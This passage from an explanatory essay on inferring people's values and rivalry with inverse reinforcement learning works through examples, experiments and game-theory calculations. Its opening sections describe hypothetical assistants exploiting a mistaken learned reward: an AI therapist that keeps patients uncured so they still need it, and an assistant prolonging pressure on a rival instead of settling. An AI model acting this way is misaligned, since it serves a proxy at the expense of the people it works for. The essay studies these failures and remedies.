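If a step in the example is a week, Ana loses 1 for each week she keeps up the pressure, gains 20 from a settlement, and waits about two years for a chance like this. The case shares the two features that Marklund and colleagues blame for the problem. The assistant can't often reach the high-reward state, because each settlement ends a dispute and the next opportunity may be years away. It can also stay as long as it likes in a state that is valuable for what it leads to but bad in itself. Their example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It might keep getting patients to resist a compulsion for a minute at a time without ever curing them, because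 a cured patient no longer needs a therapist.

The three-state model leaves out Ben's reactions, though. In the model, a settlement is always one step away, whatever the assistant does. A real Ben might give in, withdraw his offer or hire more lawyers himself. If he concludes from Ana's preparations that she wants to ruin him, he may fight harder, and the assistant will then have more records of fighting to learn from. But Ana gets the lawyers' bills and can dismiss the assistant, which the model also leaves out.

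### When the mistake does no harm

Changing the example slightly can make the error harmless. If the assistant has a 1 in 10 chance of leaving the common state, a round takes only 12 steps. Always moving then earns 1.75 per step under the learned reward, compared with 1 for staying in the instrumental state, so the assistant does what the person wants. With a learned reward of 1, the error is harmless whenever ε is above 1/19. It is also harmless if the assistant can't stay in the instrumental state, such as when a court sets a deadline.

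A short-sighted assistant may be safe too. With the discount of 0.9 per step used for the simulated football match, an assistant in the instrumental state would value staying there at 10 and moving on at about 20, so it would move on and settle. The theorem is about averages over an unlimited future, so it fits an assistant that manages disputes for decades better than one hired for a single case.

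Incompetence can also protect people. In the first table, the assistant that chooses at random earns 0.09 per step, while the one that expertly maximises the wrong reward loses 1. The same three researchers make this point more broadly in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which gives conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe but a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward for outcomes causes a catastrophe. They note that most known cases of agents exploiting a faulty reward were benign, and they prove that under their conditions the right limit on an agent's capabilities makes it useful as well as safe.

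The form of the error also matters. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, suppose that people judge each act by its advantage, or how far it falls short of the best act available. The best act in any state scores 0 and worse acts score below 0, so an assistant that mistakes advantage for reward gains nothing by repeating an act. In the example, moving scores 0, and staying in the instrumental state scores −1.19.

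This protection depends on accurate estimates. Suppose the learner's scores for both acts in the instrumental state are 1.3 too high, so moving scores 1.3 and staying scores 0.11. An assistant that picks the act with the higher score will still move. But an assistant that tries to accumulate the scores will stay, because getting 0.11 at every step adds up to more than getting 1.3 once every 102 steps. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend picking the act with the highest score and not treating the scores as rewards.

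People can also correct the assistant as it works. Ibarz and colleagues found that an agent kept exploiting the learned reward only when they stopped collecting new human feedback. If the assistant kept learning from Ana, she could object the first time it turned down a good offer. Van Roy suggests that a system should ask the person before acting whenever it is unsure of the reward and a mistake could be serious.

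### Comparing records with the same ending

Marklund and Van Roy's solution is to learn the reward and the long-run value as two separate functions. They tested it on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach one corner. One wrongly believed the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so the two made different choices between clips. The method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

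The method learned faster when both clips ended in the same square, because the long-run values then cancelled out. The assistant could apply the same idea to Ana by showing her two records that end in the same settlement, one with ten more weeks of pressure on Ben. If she prefers the shorter one, she probably doesn't value the pressure for its own sake.

A rival makes this comparison harder to set up. Ten more weeks of pressure may leave Ben angrier, so two records with the same settlement don't necessarily end in the same state. The method also needs Ana to compare outcomes. A learner that only watches her actions has less evidence, since they may not show whether she got what she wanted.

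### Inferring values from other values

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) proposes that a learner should also infer people's values from their other values. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if we've never seen them run from one, because we know that people value their health. In the paper's main example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. A learner that records only how much she values being vaccinated misses that she values it because she doesn't want the flu.

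De Font-Reaulx says an IRL system might naturally infer that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. This slightly understates what IRL can do, because a system with a model of what vaccines do could also attribute her choice to a wish to avoid the flu. But it couldn't determine from her choice alone which explanation was right.

The proposed formula makes the connection explicit. The value of an outcome is its intrinsic worth plus its impact on every other outcome that it affects. In the simple version, its impact on another outcome x is

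(value of x − value of not getting x) × (probability of x with it − probability of x without it).

The formula works well for Ana at first. Suppose a settlement is worth 20 to her and having the upper hand is worth −1 in itself. She thinks Ben has a 60 per cent chance of settling if she has the upper hand and a 10 per cent chance if she doesn't. Having the upper hand is then worth −1 + 20 × 0.5 = 9 to her. If Ben makes a binding offer that doesn't depend on her strength, the two probabilities become equal and having the upper hand is worth only −1. An assistant that used the formula would then stop building up her position and accept the offer, while one that had stored only the 9 would keep building. The rewards learned from auctions with strong bidders failed against weaker ones in much the same way.

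So the proposal can handle a means that a rival has forced on someone, but only if the learner knows what that person expected the rival to do. The 9 would also fit if Ana thought her strength made no difference to Ben's decision and simply enjoyed having him at her mercy. To rule this out, the learner needs to know how likely she thought Ben was to settle if she were weak. If she always took care to be strong, her records may contain no case in which she was weak.

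The probabilities of Ben's decisions are also harder to model than a vaccine's effect, because what he decides may depend on what he thinks Ana will do next. The flu doesn't depend on expectations about Miriam. The learner would have to model Ben's values and beliefs, including what he believes about Ana's. De Font-Reaulx's paper offers an argument and a formula but no experiment, and none of its examples involve a rival.

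What the learner knows about Ana outside the dispute could still help. If she hates paying lawyers and usually avoids quarrels, she probably doesn't want the upper hand for its own sake. General knowledge about people supports the same conclusion, since few people collect legal evidence for its own sake. General knowledge is a less reliable guide to whether someone wants to win, since Sheremeta's contest for a prize of zero suggests that some people value winning in itself.

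De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when a person's values rest on false beliefs, as with someone who smokes only because he thinks it is harmless. Ana may also be wrong to think that Ben won't settle without pressure. But her distrust may be making Ben refuse, whereas tobacco has the same effect on the smoker whatever he believes. Even if the assistant persuaded her to trust Ben, she could lose by easing the pressure before he had learned to trust her.

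## Watching the same person in different situations

The records of Ana's disputes couldn't show whether she enjoyed having the upper hand over Ben, because she always made sure she had it. A learner can find out more about such motives by watching the same person with different rivals or under different rules, and looking for one set of preferences that explains all of that person's choices.

### A choice that reveals the rivalry weight

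Suppose that a learner offers Ana two outcomes, with her own money first and a stranger's second:

(5, 5) or (4, 0).

Ana values (5, 5) at 5 − 5k and (4, 0) at 4, so she chooses (4, 0) only if k is above 0.2. No choice in a contest for a fixed prize could show this, because the total there can't change, whereas here Ana can give up 1 to deprive the stranger of 5. The stranger can't do anything to her, so fear doesn't explain a choice of (4, 0).

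The learner can then test whether Ana would give up more of her own payoff to lower the other player's. If she also prefers (3, 0) to (5, 5), her k is above 0.4. A choice between (4, 10) and (3, 3) helps to separate two kinds of rivalry. Someone who hates being behind but gets no pleasure from being ahead may choose (3, 3) here and still prefer (5, 5) to (4, 0). Someone with a constant k of 0.5 also chooses (3, 3), but prefers (4, 0) to (5, 5).

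Psychologists measure social value orientation, or how people weigh their own results against someone else's, by asking them to choose among ways of dividing points. A typical question offers three possible divisions.

| Type | Points for me | Points for the other | Best choice if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 480 | 80 | k is above 0.3 |
| Individualistic | 540 | 280 | k is between −0.3 and 0.3 |
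| Prosocial | 480 | 480 | k is below −0.3 |

In 2004, Au and Kwong reviewed 47 studies and found that about 46 per cent of people were prosocial, 38 per cent individualistic and 12 per cent competitive. Competitive people consistently give up points to leave the other person with fewer, but the points are often worth little or nothing, so they lose little by doing this. The prosocial option also splits the points equally, so some people may choose it because they like equality. Aksoy and Weesie (2012), in *Beliefs about the social orientations of others*, therefore estimated two weights for each person, one on the other's outcome and one on the difference between the two outcomes.

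### Opponents who play differently

Outside the laboratory, a learner can rarely choose what to offer Ana, but it may see her play against several opponents. Fu and colleagues suggested using such a record to reach player-agnostic rationality, their standard for rewards that work against any opponent. The standard compares only the best results available, not the actions that produce them. In Chicken, a reward that swapped the payoffs for swerving and going straight would meet it while getting every action wrong. So the learner also has to check that the reward explains the play it has seen.

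Several opponents help because each one gives a different average of the same unknown payoffs. Suppose Ana is an imperfect player with a precision of 1. She swerves 73 per cent of the time against a driver who goes straight one time in five, and 95 per cent of the time against a driver who goes straight two times in five. From the logarithms of these odds, swerving is worth 1 more than going straight against the first driver and 3 more against the second. Let a be the advantage of swerving when the other driver swerves, and b its advantage when the other driver goes straight. Then

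0.8a + 0.2b = 1,

0.6a + 0.4b = 3.

The solution is a = −1 and b = 9, which are the true values. The learner can now predict that Ana will usually go straight against a driver who always swerves, although its data include no such encounter.

It still doesn't know whether she would like the other driver to give way, because the equations compare only her own acts.

### Surroundings that change

The same remedy works for people who act alone. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) divides a person's reward into two parts. One part, such as concern for her health, stays the same across tasks, while the other is specific to each task and known to the learner. The learner can never identify the first part by watching a single task, but if it chooses the tasks, it can find that part by repeatedly halving the range of its possible values.

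The learner puts the person in a situation where she can stay or leave for a place worth 0, and adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. If she stays despite a penalty of 0.5, the situation is worth at least 0.5 to her. If she leaves, it is worth at most 0.5. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so for a reward between −1 and 1, ten choices narrow the range to about 0.002. Raising the penalty for choosing (4, 0) narrows the range for k in the same way. Amin and Singh had earlier shown, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that a learner can infer rewards by changing only the environment, without adding bonuses. Both results assume that the person always does what is best for her, but a real person's choices near the threshold would be less consistent.

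This guarantee doesn't hold if the learner can't choose the tasks. If the same task keeps coming up, the learner can copy what the person does but never finds out why. Amin and colleagues can then guarantee only a limit on the number of serious mistakes, provided that the person demonstrates the right behaviour after each one. The limit grows roughly with the square of the number of unknown rewards.

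Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test of whether two environments are enough to identify the reward. They assume the same kind of imperfect choices that gave Ana's early mornings a value of 2.2. In one environment, the learner can choose a number Φ for each situation without changing the predicted behaviour. Two environments with S situations give 2S such numbers, and requiring both sets to lead to the same reward produces a system of linear equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this system has rank 2S − 1, which means the equations leave only one shared constant undetermined.

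Rolland and colleagues simulated two experts with the same reward on a grid of 100 squares. One expert slipped to a random neighbouring square 40 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. This difference let the researchers recover the reward up to a constant. They could also do so with two experts who slipped equally often but discounted the future differently.

Watching a person in any number of environments won't fully reveal their values if part of the situation changes independently of everything else. Ana's choices can't show how much she dislikes rain in itself, because none of them affects the weather. Similarly, if a rival takes no notice of her and she can't influence whether he is there, her behaviour may not show whether she likes or hates his presence.

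A learner that can't identify a person's reward may still predict her behaviour well. Rolland and colleagues studied experts in a grid where wind pushed them about. They could never identify the reward, but after watching four experts in different winds, they could predict the best behaviour in any other wind. In a model of a company's investments, knowing that the reward was a weighted sum of output, capital and investment made it fully identifiable.

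### Rivals with more or less to lose

On the platform, an Ana who values the seat at 4 and has k = 1 behaves exactly like an Ana who values it at 8 and doesn't mind Ben. A different rival can separate them. Carla gets off at the next stop, so the seat is worth only 1 to her, compared with 4 to Ben. For Ana, the advantage of coming early is

(value to Ana + k × value to the rival) / 2 − 1.

The table gives this advantage and, at a precision of 1, how often she comes early.

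| Ana | Against Ben | Against Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Values the seat at 4, k = 0 | 1 (73%) | 1 (73%) |
| Values the seat at 4, k = 1 | 3 (95%) | 1.5 (82%) |
| Values the seat at 8, k = 0 | 3 (95%) | 3 (95%) |

Only the spiteful Ana competes less hard when her rival has less to lose. A learner that assumed k = 0 and observed her only against Ben would estimate that the seat was worth 8 to her, and an assistant might then pay 7 for a reservation she values at 4.

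Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this idea into a general method. In their model,

a person's reward = her own intrinsic reward + λ × the average intrinsic reward of the others in her group.

The altruism level λ is positive for kind people and negative for hostile ones. With two people, it is simply −k.

Their main theorem covers games with n players, drawn from n + 1 people so that everyone can play in at least two different groups. Each group must play a quantal response equilibrium, and the two groups must behave differently enough to satisfy a rank condition like Rolland and colleagues', with companions in place of environments. The learner can then find everyone's λ exactly and their intrinsic rewards up to a constant. In a single group, a wrong λ can still fit the behaviour if someone's rewards are changed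 to compensate, but the same change will not make it fit the second group's behaviour. The proof assumes the precision is known, though the method estimates it.

The method works as follows:

1. For each group, find many strategies that could plausibly have produced the recorded play.
2. Propose intrinsic rewards and a λ for each person.
3. Work out how each person, making quantal response errors, would respond to the others' strategies under this proposal. Measure how far their own strategy is from that response, and keep the largest gap.
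4. Give more probability to proposals with small gaps, averaging over the plausible strategies and over different levels of precision.

It is fast because it never has to compute an equilibrium. Villin and Dimitrakakis tested it on random games with 512 situations and three players at a time, drawn from a pool of four. Every method got the same number of demonstrations. In the table, random guessing would produce an error of 1.

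| Method | Groups observed | Error in λ |
|---|---|---|
| Villin and Dimitrakakis | Four | 0.02 |
| Villin and Dimitrakakis | One | 0.35 |
| Haynam and colleagues, adapted to include λ | One | 0.86 |
| Yu and colleagues, adapted to include λ | One | 3.31 |

The first two rows are the fairest test of the idea, since only the number of groups differs. A slower method from the same paper had an error of only 0.06 with one group and 0.04 with four. It assumes that the players have reached an equilibrium, which was true of the simulated players.

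### A kitchen assistant that tries to be kind

A second test used a simulated kitchen where two of three chefs work each shift. One chef wants to deliver meals, one wants to cook them, and one wants both. All three are indifferent or slightly hostile to each other, with k between 0 and 0.25, and a chef can obstruct a colleague by blocking the cooking pot. After learning from their shifts, an AI replaced one chef. It pursued what it had learned both that chef and the remaining chef wanted, and the researchers varied the weight on the remaining chef's wants from strongly hostile to strongly kind.

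When trained on records from all three pairs of chefs, the AI affected its partner almost exactly as an AI given the true rewards would have. The error in the partner's results was 0.03, compared with 0.33 when the same method was trained on only one pair. Haynam and colleagues' method, also trained on one pair, had an error of 0.45. When the researchers made that AI give its partner's interests more weight, the partner did no better and sometimes did worse.

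The AI was wrong about what its partner wanted. If a learner mistakes a chef's spite for a taste in cooking, an assistant that tries to please the chef will pursue the wrong goal. Giving more weight to what the chef supposedly wants will make the assistant pursue that goal harder.

No human took part in these tests. The method also assumes that people know what their companions want and have the same λ towards everyone, but a real chef may like one colleague and loathe another. Villin and Dimitrakakis treat quantal response equilibria as unique, but some games have more than one. For example, fairly precise hunters can settle on either stags or hares. Having more than one equilibrium matters more for predicting how a new group will play than for explaining play the learner has already seen.

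### Partners who bring out competition

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each gains by not cooperating. Kuhlman and Marshello in 1975 had people play such games repeatedly against three kinds of partner. One always cooperated and one never did. The third played tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Van Lange and Visser (1999), in *Locomotion in Social Dilemmas*, summarise the results:

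| Player | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner never cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | Cooperates | Cooperates | Stops cooperating |
| Individualistic | Cooperates much less | Cooperates | Doesn't cooperate |
| Competitive | Doesn't cooperate | Doesn't cooperate | Doesn't cooperate |

All three types look competitive against the partner who never cooperates. Against the partner who plays tit for tat, a selfish person looks as kind as a prosocial one, but a competitor stands out by passing up money to avoid helping the partner. Selfish and prosocial people behave differently with the partner who always cooperates, because a selfish person can exploit that partner without retaliation.

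In *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, Kelley and Stahelski (1970) found that cooperators who face a competitor soon start to behave competitively too. Competitors therefore meet competition everywhere and conclude that everyone is competitive, while cooperators see both kinds of behaviour and believe that people differ.

A learner can make the competitor's mistake of overestimating how many people want to compete. Suppose that 20 per cent of people are competitors, that everyone else cooperates until a partner refuses to, and that people meet in random pairs. In 64 per cent of pairs, both partners are cooperators. In the other 36 per cent, both end up competing, so 36 per cent of people compete although only 20 per cent wanted to. If the learner's records come only from competitors' games, they show everyone competing. Opening moves would be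 better evidence, because nobody is responding to a partner yet.

Even opening moves depend on what people expect. *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (2025) reports 12 studies with 2,615 participants in which people overestimated how much others see the world as zero-sum. Someone who makes this mistake may compete in self-defence against a person who never meant to compete. The theory in *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) predicts that confidence in an expectation also matters. If two people are equally altruistic and expect the same generosity from a partner, the more confident one will cooperate more. The paper proposes an experiment to test this. If the prediction is right, a learner that ignores confidence will wrongly infer that the less confident person is less altruistic.

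### The same game under another name

People can behave differently even when the rules and the partners stay the same. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had American students and Israeli pilots play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which was called the Community Game for some players and the Wall Street Game for others. In the first round, about two thirds of the American students cooperated in the Community Game and about one third in the Wall Street Game. The name influenced the players far more than people who knew them had expected, and the players' reputations did not predict who cooperated.

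A learner that saw each student play under only one name would infer two populations with different values. But the name may have changed what players expected of each other rather than what they wanted. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tested this in 2012 with a Community Game and a Stock Market Game. They again found more cooperation in the Community Game, but the difference vanished when one player moved first and the other saw that move before choosing, and when only one of the two players had a choice. If the word "community" made people kinder, it should have done so in these versions too, so the name seems to have worked mainly through expectations.

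Experimenters can also control what people expect by replacing the partner with a machine. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) told people that their opponent was a robot that would cooperate until they failed to, and then never again. They also varied the chance that the game would continue after each round. Suppose that a round pays 3 to each player if both cooperate, 1 to each if neither does, and 5 to a player who exploits the other. Somebody who cares only about money should then cooperate if the chance of another round is above one half and refuse if it is below. A person who cooperates at a chance of one quarter is making a mistake or has a bias towards cooperating, since the robot gains nothing from kindness. A learner could subtract this bias from the same person's cooperation with human partners to estimate how much of that cooperation comes from concern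 for the partners.

### When wants differ from one setting to another

All these methods work only if something about the person stays constant. Yet somebody may be generous to her sister, indifferent to strangers and merciless at chess. The share of people who seem rivalrous varies with the setting. About 12 per cent of people usually give the competitive answer to the question about points, which requires a k above 0.3. About half the people in Solnick and Hemenway's survey chose to be poorer but ahead of others, which requires almost the same k. When only one person had a working button, attacking required a k of just 0.1, and one in 26 did it. These were different people, and some of those in the survey may only have feared falling behind. The figures therefore don't prove that any individual's k changes, but they make it doubtful that each person has a single k.

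If a learner lets k take a new value in every setting, it can explain any behaviour it sees but can't predict what the person will do in a new setting. It is better to assume that k is constant and test that assumption. After watching Ana against Ben and Carla, the learner infers that she values the seat at 4 and has k = 1. It can then predict that against Dan, to whom the seat is worth 2, she will come early 88 per cent of the time. If she comes early only 60 per cent of the time, something in the model is wrong. She may like Dan better than the others, or she may not know what the seat is worth to him, and the failed prediction won't show which.

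### When nobody can arrange the comparison

Nobody can rerun the First World War or a financial crisis under different conditions, so a learner has to use the situations that happened to occur. Amin and colleagues describe this as nature choosing the tasks. Rolland and colleagues point out that economic conditions are always changing, which gives a learner the varied situations it needs, but only if what the person wants stays the same. A state may have a new government by its next crisis, so a learner that compares the two crises may be comparing two sets of leaders.

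People also choose their rivals. Van Lange and Visser let players move between five versions of a social dilemma that differed in how much the partners' results depended on each other. With a tit-for-tat partner, competitors chose versions with less mutual dependence than other players did. A learner with data only from close partnerships would therefore have too few examples of competitors, and most of those examples would involve partners they could exploit.

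The bias can also create spite where none exists. Suppose that Ana is indifferent to her rivals and can take either of two trains. She takes Ben's when she is tired and a seat is worth 8 to her, and Carla's when she is rested and a seat is worth 4. The advantage of coming early is then 3 on Ben's train and 1 on Carla's. A learner that assumes the seat is always worth the same to her has to solve

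(v + 4k) / 2 − 1 = 3,

(v + k) / 2 − 1 = 1,

where v is what the seat is worth to her. The answer is k = 1.33 and v = 2.67. A woman who has no feelings about either rival now appears to mind Ben's comfort more than she values her own, and more mornings of the same kind will only make the learner surer of it. A timetable change that moved Ben and Carla onto each other's trains would expose the mistake, because Ana would still come early more often on the days when she was tired.
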